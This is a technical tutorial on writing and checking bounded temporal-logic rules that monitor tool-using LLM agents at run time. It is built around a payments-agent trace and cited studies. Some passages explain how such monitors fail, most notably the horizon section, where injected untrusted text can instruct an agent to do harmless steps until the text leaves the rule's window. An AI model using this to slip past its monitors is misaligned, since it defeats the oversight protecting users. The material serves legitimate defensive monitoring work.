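# Bounded temporal-logic rules for monitoring learned systems at run time: how to write them, check them and judge what they guarantee

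## Traces, monitors and operators that look back

Runtime verification checks a running system by comparing a record of its behaviour with a precisely written rule. Many such rules concern order and time. For example, a payments program might be allowed to pay only if a manager approved within the last three steps, or be required to produce a receipt within two steps of paying. Temporal logic is a notation for these rules. A temporal rule is bounded when each of its time operators covers only a fixed range of steps or seconds. A monitor is a program that reads the record event by event and reports whether the system follows the rule. Monitors are fairly new to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. These systems include language-model agents that call software tools, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and controllers that act on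 what a trained vision system detects.

One reason to monitor learned systems at run time is that their code does not show when they will act. In a hand-written payments program, a reviewer can find the line that issues the payment and read the conditions around it. The code of a language-model agent is mostly a loop that sends text to a model and executes the tool call that comes back. Nothing in the loop specifies when a payment will happen, because that depends on the model's weights and the text it receives. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that formal verification before deployment is impractical for language models because they are stochastic and change with continual updates. This vision paper reports no measurements, but its point about updates is hard to dispute, because a proof about a model's weights no longer applies once they change.

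Checking each action by itself would miss violations that depend on earlier actions. Reading an email is harmless, and so is paying a supplier, but paying a supplier just after reading a stranger's email with new bank details may not be. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler example of a rule that authentication must come before data access. Inspecting the data access alone cannot show whether the rule was followed. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs of an agent that a check on the final answer cannot tell apart. In one run the agent searches, reads a file and then answers; in the other it gives the same answer without retrieving anything.

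Not every policy needs history, though. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an offline study on the agent-security benchmarks AgentDojo and STAC, separates policies that depend only on the current call from those that depend on earlier data or on how long ago something happened. On the recorded runs, five of the study's own obligations needed only the current call. For such policies, a designer can write an ordinary per-call check instead of a temporal-logic rule.

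### One run or all runs

The older way to check a temporal rule is model checking, which decides whether every infinite execution of a model of the system satisfies the rule. A positive answer covers runs that nobody has observed, but the result applies only to the model. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out that a model with deliberately loose parts may contain executions that cannot occur in reality, so a negative answer can be misleading. For a black box, which an observer knows only through its executions, there is no reliable model to check. A payments agent is close to a black box even for a developer who holds the weights, because its behaviour also depends on users, inboxes and web pages that nobody has modelled.

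A monitor checks one run at a time. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes this as trading coverage for scalability, and acknowledges that a method that examines single traces cannot prove a system correct. If a monitor checks ten thousand runs of a payments agent and raises no alarm, that shows only that those runs kept the rule. Predicting whether the next run will keep it is a statistical problem that the logic does not help solve. However, the monitor can also check the next run as it happens.

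*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats runtime verification as a supplement to static verification, useful where a pipeline contains a language model and the whole system cannot yet be proved correct. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on them, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They also give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, so "most mature" means only more mature than the alternatives.

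The notation is much older than these systems. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, used temporal logic to reason about programs, including operating systems that are never supposed to halt. He focused on invariance (a condition holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one condition arises, another follows), and explicitly set aside whether a response takes microseconds or ten seconds. Metric temporal logic later added time bounds. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985), in *The Glory of the Past*, argued for operators that look backwards, and Reynolds (2000), in *More Past Glories*, continued the argument. These operators make formulas easier to write and process, though they add no expressive power to linear temporal logic, as Kupferman and Pnueli (1995) remark in *Once and For All*. Runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Havelund and Roşu, at NASA's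 Ames Research Center, then published a translation from past-time formulas to monitoring code, with Java programs among its targets. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced a third verdict, "inconclusive", for rules that a partial observation does not settle. Work on language-model agents followed from 2025. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) combined temporal formulas with hooks, which are points in an agent's loop where outside code can run. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applied past operators to workflows distributed among several agents.

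### A payments agent in eight events

A trace is the sequence of events recorded so far in one run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The paper's monitors neither read nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one event, such as "this event is a payment". Bollig treats an event as the set of propositions true at that step, so several propositions, or none, can be true of one event.

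The following trace comes from an imaginary agent that pays invoices.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | approve | idle | pay | untrusted text read | receipt | pay | revoke | pay |

Each entry in the trace is an interpretation. Some program had to decide that the text at event 4 was untrusted and that the message at event 1 counted as an approval, and temporal logic has no way to check those decisions. If the program labels an event wrongly, the monitor still evaluates the rule correctly, but on a false record.

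The monitor's verdict is satisfied ("true"), violated ("false") or undecided ("?"). In Bollig's account, the monitor may report "true" or "false" only when the observations so far determine whether the rule holds, and it reports "?" otherwise.

### What each operator means

Propositional logic can combine facts about one event, but a formula needs temporal operators to refer to other events. In the table, A and B stand for any formulas, i is the event at which the monitor evaluates the operator, and k is a whole number of at least 1.

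| Operator | Notation | True at event i exactly when | Value when event 1 is the only event so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | Y A | event i−1 exists and A is true there | false |
| Once | O A | A is true at some event from 1 to i | same as A |
| Historically | H A | A is true at every event from 1 to i | same as A |
| Since | A S B | B is true at some event j up to i, and A is true at every event after j, up to and including i | same as B |
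| Once, windowed | O≤k A | A is true at i or at one of the k events before it | same as A |
| Historically, windowed | H≤k A | A is true at i and at each of the k events before it that exist | same as A |
| Since, windowed | A S≤k B | as for since, with j at most k steps before i | same as B |
| Eventually within k steps | ◇≤k A | A is true at i or at one of the next k events | true if A is true, otherwise undecided |
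| Always within k steps | □≤k A | A is true at i and at each of the next k events | false if A is false, otherwise undecided |

Past-time LTL is linear temporal logic with only the backward-looking operators, without windows. Previous and since are enough to define the others. "Once A" is the same as "true since A", and "historically A" means that "not A" was never true. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) defines the windowed operators in the same way from a windowed since. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) does too, but writes P for once, one of several differences in notation across this literature.

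All the windows include the current event, so O≤3 inspects up to four events, and a team that wants "one of the last three events, counting this one" has to write O≤2. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) uses this inclusive reading for discrete steps and keeps the exclusive one for continuous time. The difference matters when two propositions can be true of the same event. If a payment call has an approval flag that the agent fills in, that flag can satisfy O≤3 approve without any earlier approval. Y O≤2 approve prevents this by checking only the three events before the payment.

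Hublet and colleagues measure windows in timestamps rather than steps. Both methods give the same window when consecutive events are exactly one time unit apart. Otherwise, a window of 30 days may contain thousands of events, or only the current one.

When fewer than k earlier events exist, the backward operators check only those that do. Windowed once is false if none of those events satisfies A, and windowed historically is true if all of them do. A payment as the first event would therefore fail a rule that requires a recent approval and pass a rule that forbids recent untrusted text. These results are sensible at the true beginning of a run but misleading when the monitor is attached partway through. A monitor started at event 5 of the trace above would wrongly find neither an approval nor untrusted text before the payment at event 6.

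The previous operator has a similar problem at the first event, and researchers define it differently there. Hublet and colleagues make it false. Havelund and Roşu give "previously A" the current value of A. They reason that monitoring can begin at any moment and that the best guess about the unseen past is that nothing was changing. Their example is a gate that is either up or down. If previous were false at the start, the gate would previously have been neither. This argument is persuasive for lasting states, but the definition works badly for momentary events such as payments, because a rule against two payments in a row, pay → ¬Y pay, would fail whenever a trace opens with a payment.

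The since operator also has a strong and a weak version. The table gives the strong version, which requires B to have happened. Havelund and Roşu also define a weak version, which is true even if B never happened, provided A has held throughout. If A is "not revoked" and B is "approved", weak since accepts a payment that nobody ever approved, as long as nobody revoked anything. The strong version is almost always the right choice for permissions.

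### Four rules on the same trace

Each of the four rules below has the form "if this event is a payment, then …". An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so all four rules hold at events 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, which are not payments, and only the payments need to be checked.

| Rule | Payment at 3 | Payment at 6 | Payment at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: pay → O≤3 approve | holds (approval at 1) | fails (none in 3–6) | fails (none in 5–8) |
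| R2: pay → (¬revoke S approve) | holds | holds (no revocation since 1) | fails (revocation at 7) |
| R3: pay → H≤3 ¬untrusted | holds | fails (untrusted text at 4) | holds (none in 5–8) |
| R4: pay → ◇≤2 receipt | holds (receipt at 5) | fails, known at 8 | undecided |

R1 and R2 are two readings of "only pay with approval". The payment at event 6 fails R1 because the approval has expired, but passes R2 because nobody has revoked the approval yet. Widening R1's window does not make it equivalent to R2. With k = 5 the payment at event 6 passes, as it does under R2, but with k = 7 the payment at event 8 also passes, one step after the revocation, because the once operator checks only whether an approval occurred within the window. A policy that needs both expiry and revocation can use the windowed since operator, pay → (¬revoke S≤3 approve), which on this trace fails at events 6 and 8.

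Increasing k makes R1 more lenient, because there are more events in which an approval can appear, but makes R3 stricter, because more events must be clean. With k = 4 instead of 3, R3 would also fail at event 8. Logic cannot determine whether it should fail there. The untrusted text of event 4 leaves the rule's window after three further events, but it may still be part of the language model's input when the agent makes its last payment.

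R4 depends on later events, so a monitor cannot always decide it at the payment itself. The payment at event 3 satisfies the rule when its receipt arrives at event 5. The payment at event 6 violates it, but the monitor knows this only at event 8, when neither of the two following events has been a receipt. The payment at event 8 stays undecided until a receipt comes or event 10 passes without one. For bounded formulas in general, *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) computes a horizon, the greatest distance the formula can reach, and notes that the truth value becomes definite once the stream has moved past that distance. The paper does not assign true or false to finite prefixes. Mission-time LTL is a related logic with closed integer intervals on its forward operators, but its evaluation function in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) returns true or false for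 every finite trace. Two correct tools could therefore check R4 on the trace up to event 8 and report different results for the last payment.

Writing a deadline as a condition on the past avoids the wait for an answer. Hublet and colleagues express "notify the user within 30 days of processing data" as a requirement that no processing took place more than 30 days ago without a notification since. R4 similarly becomes "there is no payment two or more steps back without a receipt since", or ¬(¬receipt S≥2 pay), where S≥2 means that the payment lies at least two steps back. This formula has a definite value at every event. It turns false at event 8, when the violation of R4 becomes known, so the alarm comes no earlier than it would with the forward-looking rule. Anyone reading the log needs to know that the alarm is attached to event 8 rather than to the payment at event 6 that caused it. The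 alarm does not cover the payment at event 8.

The word "verdict" is ambiguous in one more way. Havelund and Roşu's monitors re-evaluate the formula at each event, so R1 produces an alarm at event 6, none at event 7 and another at event 8. The lack of an alarm at event 7 does not cancel the one at event 6. Bauer and colleagues instead judge whether the run as a whole satisfies the property. If "always" is added in front of R1, their verdict is inconclusive up to event 5 and permanently false from event 6. Even in a run with no violations, the verdict cannot become true while the agent can still make another payment, because that payment might come without approval.

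"Always R1" is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows in some finite trace and nothing afterwards can undo it. The payment at event 6 is such a violation. A liveness property is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. "Every payment eventually gets a receipt" is a liveness property because it sets no limit on the delay. A receipt could always still come, so no finite trace can show a violation. R4 has a two-step limit, so waiting longer cannot satisfy it, and "always R4" is therefore a safety property too.

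These examples put "always" in front of a condition on the past. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that the properties of this form are exactly the safety properties if the condition can be any property of the trace so far. Past-time LTL can express only some of those conditions, and formulas whose windows are all bounded can express even fewer.

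## Writing a policy as a bounded formula

Policies for tool-using agents tend to specify what must or must not have happened before the agent takes a certain kind of action. The five reusable rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* all follow this pattern. Each requires approval before a class of risky action (deleting things, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings).

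Suppose a company tells its payments agent: "Pay a supplier only if a manager approved the payment within the last 24 hours." Five decisions turn this sentence into a formula.

1. Name the triggering event. Here it is a payment, so the formula begins "pay →". The words "only if" put the payment on the left. The reverse, approve → pay, would require a payment at every approval.
2. Name the condition on the past, which is a manager's approval.
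3. Choose the operator. An approval is a momentary event that needs to have occurred once, which gives pay → O approve.
4. Choose the window. The rule allows 24 hours of clock time, which gives pay → O[0,24h] approve. Square brackets include the endpoints, so an approval exactly 24 hours old still counts. Writing O[0,24h) would exclude it.
5. Bind the data. "The payment" in the English sentence is one particular payment, so the approval has to match it. With p for the payee and a for the amount, the formula becomes pay(p, a) → O[0,24h] approve(p, a).

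The resulting formula still needs "always" in front, because a bare implication describes only one event. Conventions differ on which event that is. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, in *Learning What to Monitor*, evaluate a general formula at the first event of a trace but a formula with only past operators at the last. If pay → O approve is evaluated at the first event without "always", it constrains only that event.

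The trigger also needs to distinguish a tool call from a successful tool call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-booking agent with one proposition for a booking call and another for a booking call whose outcome confirms success. A rule against booking too early needs the first proposition, since the agent should not even attempt the call, while a rule that the trip must get booked needs the second, since a failed call books nothing.

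### Recurring patterns

Most rules about order and time are variations on a few patterns. The first four in the table match R1 to R4.

| Pattern | Formula | Plain reading | Effect of a longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent approval | pay → O≤k approve | An approval occurred at this event or one of the k before it | Laxer |
| Standing permission | pay → (¬revoke S approve) | Someone approved, and nobody has revoked since | No window |
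| Quiet period | pay → H≤k ¬untrusted | The agent read no untrusted text at this event or the k before it | Stricter |
| Response by a deadline | pay → ◇≤k receipt | A receipt arrives at this event or one of the next k | Laxer |
| Minimum delay | execute → O[a,b] request | A request occurred at least a and at most b ago | Laxer if b rises, stricter if a rises |
| Renewed confirmation | send → (H ¬untrusted ∨ (¬untrusted S confirm)) | The agent has read no untrusted text, or someone has confirmed since it last did | No window |
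| Rate limit | pay → (number of payments in the last k steps ≤ n) | This payment is at most the nth in the window | Stricter |

The minimum delay is useful for cooling-off periods. In an example from Brunello and colleagues, an arbiter grants resources, and a request must precede each grant by at least 2.1 and at most 7.4 time units. Without the time limits, they write the rule as grant → Y O request, which does not count a request made in the same event as the grant.

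The renewed-confirmation rule uses the weak since, written out as a disjunction. Unlike a permission, the rule should hold if the agent has never read untrusted text, even if nobody has confirmed anything.

Papers on agents often express order rules with forward-looking operators. Anand and colleagues write "no booking before a distance check" as ¬book W check. Here W means "weak until", so no booking occurs until a check does, and if no check ever occurs, no booking does either. The equivalent backward-looking rule, "always (book → O check)", is easier to audit because an auditor can judge each booking separately.

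A log may end before a deadline has passed. By default, the monitoring tool MonPoly adds a final time point with a very late timestamp, on the assumption that nothing happens after the log ends (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). A payment still waiting for its receipt then becomes a violation. That is reasonable for a finished run, but it will produce false alarms if the log was cut off partway through.

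### A window or a since-clause, steps or seconds

A since-clause suits a permission that lasts until a recorded event ends it, and a time window suits one that expires after a fixed time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes an invented smart-building log with one rule of each kind. One rule allows a temperature setting above 28 only in maintenance mode, expressed as "maintenance has been switched on and not switched off since". A window could not replace this clause, because maintenance may last ten minutes or two days.

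The other rule allows a compressor to start only if the damper in its zone opened within the last three hours, so MonPoly flags a start four hours after the opening. If the rule is meant to ensure that the damper is open, the window is a poor proxy, because a damper that opened four hours ago may well still be open. If the log also recorded closings, the rule could check directly that the damper has not closed since it opened, using ¬damper_close S damper_open.

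Since-clauses depend on the log recording the event that ends them. If a manager revokes an approval by telephone and nobody records it, pay → (¬revoke S approve) keeps accepting payments indefinitely. With a window, as in pay → (¬revoke S[0,24h] approve), the formula stops accepting them 24 hours after the latest approval.

When a window is the right choice, its unit matters as much as its length. If the unit is a step, someone has to decide what counts as one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts only the agent's own actions. It attaches a tool's result to the call that produced it and doesn't count user input as a step. Looking up an invoice therefore takes one step in the paper's framework, ContrAgent, but two in a trace that lists the call and the result separately, so a rule with k = 3 means something different in each.

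Filtering the log causes a similar problem for step windows, because it could make an approval from twenty calls ago look like the previous event. For its generic rules, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* drops every event that matches none of its action classes. This is harmless for an unwindowed "once", which requires only that the approval happened before the payment, and for clock windows if the timestamps are kept.

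Clock time is the natural unit for approvals, spending limits and legal deadlines, which people already state in hours and days. It suits a quiet period after untrusted text less well, because the text stays in the model's input even if the agent sits idle overnight. Counting steps works somewhat better, though an agent can use up the window with harmless calls. If the surrounding software records when it clears the model's context, a since-clause removes the need to guess a window length. The rule pay → ¬(¬clear S untrusted) forbids payment while any untrusted text remains uncleared.

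### When a shorter window is the laxer rule

Shortening the window can make a rule stricter or looser, as R1 and R3 showed. It tightens "pay only if recently approved" but loosens "do not pay soon after reading untrusted text", because cutting that window from twenty steps to five lets the agent pay sooner.

Whether a longer window makes a rule looser or stricter depends on the operator and where it appears. An approval within the last three steps is also within the last five, so lengthening the window of "once" can only change its value from false to true. The same holds for "since" and "eventually". "Historically" behaves the opposite way, because a clean run of five steps includes a clean run of three, but a clean run of three may not extend to five. Negating an operator reverses the effect, and so does putting it on the left side of an implication. For example, a quiet period can be written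 as H≤k ¬untrusted or, equivalently, as ¬O≤k untrusted, and a longer window makes it stricter in either form.

In some rules, widening one window makes the rule stricter, while widening another makes it looser. "A payment soon after untrusted text needs a recent approval" becomes (pay ∧ O≤k untrusted) → O≤k approve. Suppose that a manager approves at event 1, the agent reads untrusted text at event 4, and it pays at event 6. With k = 1 the payment passes, because the untrusted text lies outside the window. With k = 2, 3 or 4 it fails, because the window includes the untrusted text but not the approval. With k = 5 it passes again, because the window includes both. An administrator who lowers k to be safe may therefore switch the rule off, so the two windows need separate names and values.

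### An approval for this payee and this amount

If a formula uses only plain propositions, an approval of a 40-euro invoice from one supplier permits a 9,000-euro transfer to another. The proposition "approve" is true of the first event and "pay" is true of the second, but the formula doesn't check that the supplier and amount match. A developer could define one proposition per supplier, but this works only for a short list fixed in advance. An attacker's account number will not be on the list, and there are too many possible amounts to define a proposition for each.

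Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables to temporal logic with time windows. The rule from the start of this section is written in full as

always, for all p and a: pay(p, a) → O[0,24h] approve(p, a).

For each payment, the monitor looks for an approval with the same two values. MonPoly takes the rule in negated form, as a description of a violation:

pay(p,a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24h] approve(p,a))

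The monitor then reports every payee and amount that satisfy the description. Basin and colleagues point out that leaving the variables free lets the reader of the alarm see which values caused the violation.

Missing variables can make a rule too lax or too strict. In a travel example from Anand and colleagues, the agent must check the distance before it books, and it may not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km. If the rule omits the origin and destination, a check of Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short route would forbid flights on every route. Evaluations can have the same problem. Anand and colleagues found that the evaluator of an existing benchmark accepted some incorrect runs because it did not check the relevant tool arguments.

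A formula with variables can still omit one it needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* discusses a recorded case in which a home agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. The study's rule forbids permanent access unless consent came earlier, but its consent proposition has no arguments, so a resident's earlier consent to access for a cleaner would also permit permanent access for the dog-walker.

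Even the full payment rule lets one approval permit any number of identical payments for 24 hours. To make each approval count once, a designer can add the condition Y(¬pay(p, a) S approve(p, a)), which requires an earlier approval with no matching payment between it and the current one. But this condition wrongly rejects the second payment when a manager approves two identical invoices in a row and the agent then pays both. Including an approval identifier in both events solves the problem, if the payment system issues one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* lists such an identifier among the twelve fields it recommends recording, and proposes binding approvals to the exact payee and amount. The benchmarks it used lack the necessary fields, so it could not test that proposal.

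### Counts, sums and rates

Plain past-time LTL has no numbers, but it can express a small fixed limit over a whole run. For example, "at most two transfers" is written ¬(transfer ∧ Y O(transfer ∧ Y O transfer)), which means that the current event is not a transfer preceded by at least two others.

Adding a window makes this much harder, because the formula has to account for how the payments are spread over it. One direct method is to list every combination of positions. Forbidding a sixth payment within 100 steps of the first would then take 75,287,520 cases, one for each way of placing five earlier payments among 100 events. With clock windows, the method fails unless something limits the number of events per hour. Sums are no easier, since each amount can take many values.

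One solution is to count outside the formula. Xiao and colleagues keep counters in ordinary program state and give the formula a proposition such as "the number of transfers so far is at most 2". The proposition is only ever true or false, so the automaton that checks the formula stays finite. But this moves part of the rule's meaning into the counter. Their example counts transfers over the whole session. A limit per hour would need a counter that also removes old transfers, and reading the formula would not reveal an error in that code.

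The other solution is a logic with aggregation, which adds operators that count or sum values. MonPoly's version works much like grouping in a database query. Basin and colleagues use it to express a fraud rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in total over 30 days. In their sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two withdrawals 40 days apart, so he does not break the rule.

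Alice's case shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. MFOTL works with sets, which do not hold duplicates, so her two $6,000 withdrawals would count as one entry and the total would be $6,000. The formula would still run, but it would miss the violation that the example is meant to show. Basin and colleagues prevent this by adding each event's position in the log, tp(i), which makes the two entries distinct.

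*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* handles duplicates with a serial number in its rule against three or more actuations of a device within six hours:

(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d,s))) AND c >= 3

Here d is the device, s the serial number and c the count for each device. Because the formula has no triggering event, it would raise another alarm at every later event in the log, even an unrelated one, as long as all three actuations remain in the window. Adding the actuation itself as a trigger would limit this to one alarm per excess actuation.

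### Formulas that parse and are still wrong

A rule can hold on every run because its trigger never occurs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the rule about disabling protections never fired on AgentDojo, whose test suites contain no tool for disabling a protection, so the lack of alarms is no evidence that the agents behaved well.

The condition can also be impossible to meet. The study examined 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, and none contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn to approve anything. On those runs, "no risky action without approval" is equivalent to "no risky action", so the study's five rules needed only the current call. Both problems are easy to find by counting how often the trigger occurs in recorded runs and how often the condition is true when it does.

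Errors at the edge of a window are harder to notice. Basin and colleagues explain their 30-day rule with the window [0,30), but the formula file they give to MonPoly has [0,30], which also counts a withdrawal exactly 30 days old. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* requires consent "less than 24 h old" but uses [0,24]. Its test log has exports at 12, 48 and 10 hours after the latest consent, but none at exactly 24 hours, which would have exposed the mismatch. Wrong units cause larger errors. MonPoly reads a bare number as seconds when the log uses Unix time, so [0,30] lasts 30 seconds, and a 30-day window has to be written [0,30d].

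A formula can also test the wrong event. Another timed rule in the same study requires an authorisation less than eight hours old before a command runs, but the formula checks for an event called "request". If that event records the agent asking for authorisation, the agent can satisfy the formula without the authorisation being granted.

At the first event of a trace, the verdict depends on whether "previous" is strong or weak. Brunello and colleagues define the strong version as false at that event and the weak version as true. Under pay → Y approve, an opening payment therefore fails with the strong version and passes with the weak one, even though no approval came before it. In prohibitions, the position of the negation also matters. With the strong version, an opening payment satisfies pay → ¬Y untrusted but violates pay → Y ¬untrusted, although the two formulas agree at every later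 event.

Quantifiers, the "for all" and "there is" of first-order logic, can change a rule's meaning without changing a single event name. Basin and colleagues discuss a policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. Their first formula puts "for all m" in front of the whole implication, which read literally requires approval from every manager. MonPoly cannot run the negated formula, because infinitely many values of m would satisfy it. The version that works moves the quantifier inside:

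publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)

This formula describes a report that no manager approved in time. MonPoly's syntax check rejected the first version, but it would not catch most of the other errors in this section.

Another risk when copying formulas from papers is confusing a policy with its violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* prints its rule about unknown payees as "always, for all p: transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)". The part after "always" describes a violation, so as a policy the formula would require a transfer to every possible payee at every event, with none of them known. The intended policy is "always, for all p: transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)".

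One of Xiao and colleagues' formulas omits the rule's trigger. The rule in English is "Send needs reconfirm after untrusted read", but the printed formula, (¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send, has no term for reading. (U is "until" and G is "always".) It only requires a confirmation before the first send. An agent that never reads untrusted text and sends without confirmation breaks the formula, though the English rule allows this. An agent that confirms, sends, reads untrusted text and sends again satisfies the formula, though the English rule forbids the second send. Xiao and colleagues report that their monitor caught a minimal violating trace for this rule and raised no alarm on a compliant one, but two traces were too few to show that the formula and the English rule differ. The renewed-confirmation pattern in the table above handles both agents correctly.

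### Translation by people and by language models

Anand and colleagues say that writing formal requirements from natural language is difficult even for human experts, citing studies by Czepa and colleagues (2019) and Greenman and colleagues (2023). Language models can produce drafts much faster, but the drafts may have the same kinds of error. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were semantically correct. These figures do not carry over directly to temporal formulas. More generally, Dantas and colleagues report that translations usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. This matters for temporal rules too, because a parser checks only the syntax.

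A correct monitor with a wrong formula can be worse than an informal check, because people have more reason to trust it. *SoK* makes this point about automated solvers, whose guarantee covers only the formula they receive, not the sentence it was translated from. It calls the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate".

Recent systems for agents restrict what the language model may write and then check the result. In ContrAgent, the model drafts a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code fills them with propositions from a fixed vocabulary. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. This review could catch the missing trigger in the example above if the English came from the formula alone and the reviewer compared it with the policy. Xiao and colleagues used libraries that people had inspected and leave the correctness of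 fully automatic translation to future work.

MENTOR tests the draft on examples instead. One language model translates the manual into formulas, while another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A deterministic program compares the labels with the formulas' results, and a third model helps resolve disagreements. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. One weakness is that the translator and the labeller read the same ambiguous text. If both take "within a day" to mean the same calendar day, they will agree even if that reading is wrong. Examples written by the policy's owner, with at least one at each edge of each time window, would be a more independent test.

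Rules can also conflict. ContrAgent checks whether its contracts can all apply and hold at the same time, and if not, it searches for the smallest sets of conflicting rules. For example, a rule that allows at most five calls and another that requires more than seven would fail this check. The check does not detect mistaken rules that are compatible with each other.

Checking the written formulas also cannot reveal missing rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, produced by 23 models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. Their library detected 75.1% of the runs, and correcting the most influential proposition by hand raised detection only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the contracts' coverage. Other labelling errors may remain because they corrected only one proposition, but the result suggests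 that most of the missed runs broke requirements missing from the library.

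## What a bounded rule can and cannot decide

A rule library can lack a requirement because nobody wrote the rule, or because no formula in the chosen notation expresses it. Better drafting helps only if such a formula exists. When every temporal operator in a rule has a bounded time window, a short calculation shows how much of the trace the verdict can depend on. This limit is enough to show that rules of this kind cannot express many requirements.

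### The horizon of a formula

The horizon of a past-time formula is the greatest number of steps it looks back. A designer can calculate it by starting with the innermost subformulas and working outward. In the table, h(A) is the horizon of A.

| Formula | Horizon |
|---|---|
| a proposition | 0 |
| ¬A | h(A) |
| A ∧ B, A ∨ B, A → B | the larger of h(A) and h(B) |
| Y A | 1 + h(A) |
| O≤k A, H≤k A | k + h(A) |
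| A S≤k B | k + the larger of h(A) and h(B) |
| O A, H A, A S B | no finite horizon |

R1 and R3 both have horizon 3. When windows are nested, their lengths add. The formula pay → O≤3 (approve ∧ H≤5 ¬untrusted) requires every payment to have a recent approval, with nothing untrusted at the approval or in the five steps before it. Its horizon is 8, because the approval may lie three steps back and the check for untrusted events goes back five more. The horizon is only an upper limit on how far back a formula's truth can depend on past events. For example, O≤5 pay ∨ ¬O≤5 pay has horizon 5, although it is true at every event.

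The limits of bounded formulas follow from a locality result. Two events match when the same propositions are true of them. If two traces each have at least h + 1 events, and their last h + 1 events match, then a formula with horizon h has the same value at the end of both.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and it covers any pair of events, not only the last ones. Suppose that event i of one trace and event j of the other each have at least h earlier events, and that the h + 1 events ending at i match those ending at j. The formula then has the same value at i and j, for these reasons:

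- A proposition depends only on the current event, and the current events match.
- The parts of a negation, conjunction or disjunction have horizons of at most h, so they have the same values at i and j, and so does the combination.
- For Y A, the formula A has horizon h − 1. Events i − 1 and j − 1 both exist, and the h events ending at each of them match. A therefore has the same value at both, and that is the value of Y A.
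- For O≤k A and H≤k A, the formula A has horizon h − k. At every distance d from 0 to k, the h − k + 1 events ending at i − d match those ending at j − d. A therefore has the same values throughout both windows, and the operators depend on nothing else. The same argument covers A S≤k B, applied to A and B together.

The traces need at least h + 1 events because the truth of a bounded formula can depend on whether the run has only just begun. For example, Y ¬untrusted is false at a payment that is the first event of a run, but true if one idle event comes before that payment.

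A similar result holds for clock windows, with seconds in place of steps. If a formula's windows reach back T seconds in total, two traces that agree on everything in the last T seconds get the same verdict. The formula must not contain "previous", though, since the previous event can be arbitrarily old.

### Untrusted text outside the window

In the eight-event trace, the agent reads untrusted text at event 4 and makes its last payment at event 8. R3 accepts that payment. A second trace differs from the first only at event 4.

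| Event | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | untrusted text read | receipt | pay | revoke | pay |
| Altered trace | idle | receipt | pay | revoke | pay |

Events 5 to 8 match, so every formula with horizon 3, including R3, has the same value at event 8 of both traces. A company that wants to accept the last payment in the altered trace and reject it in the original needs a rule with a longer horizon.

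A horizon of 4 separates these two traces, but one more idle event before the last payment makes them indistinguishable again. A longer horizon only raises the number of harmless steps the agent needs before it can pay. This is a serious weakness if an attacker wrote the text, because the attacker can include an instruction to do other work first.

### What a since-clause adds

In *The Theory of Definite Automata*, Perles, Rabin and Shamir (1963) studied machines whose actions likewise depend only on the last k inputs, for some fixed k. They took the underlying notion from Kleene. In this theory, a language is a set of traces, and it is definite if, for some fixed m, the last m events of a trace determine whether the trace belongs to it.

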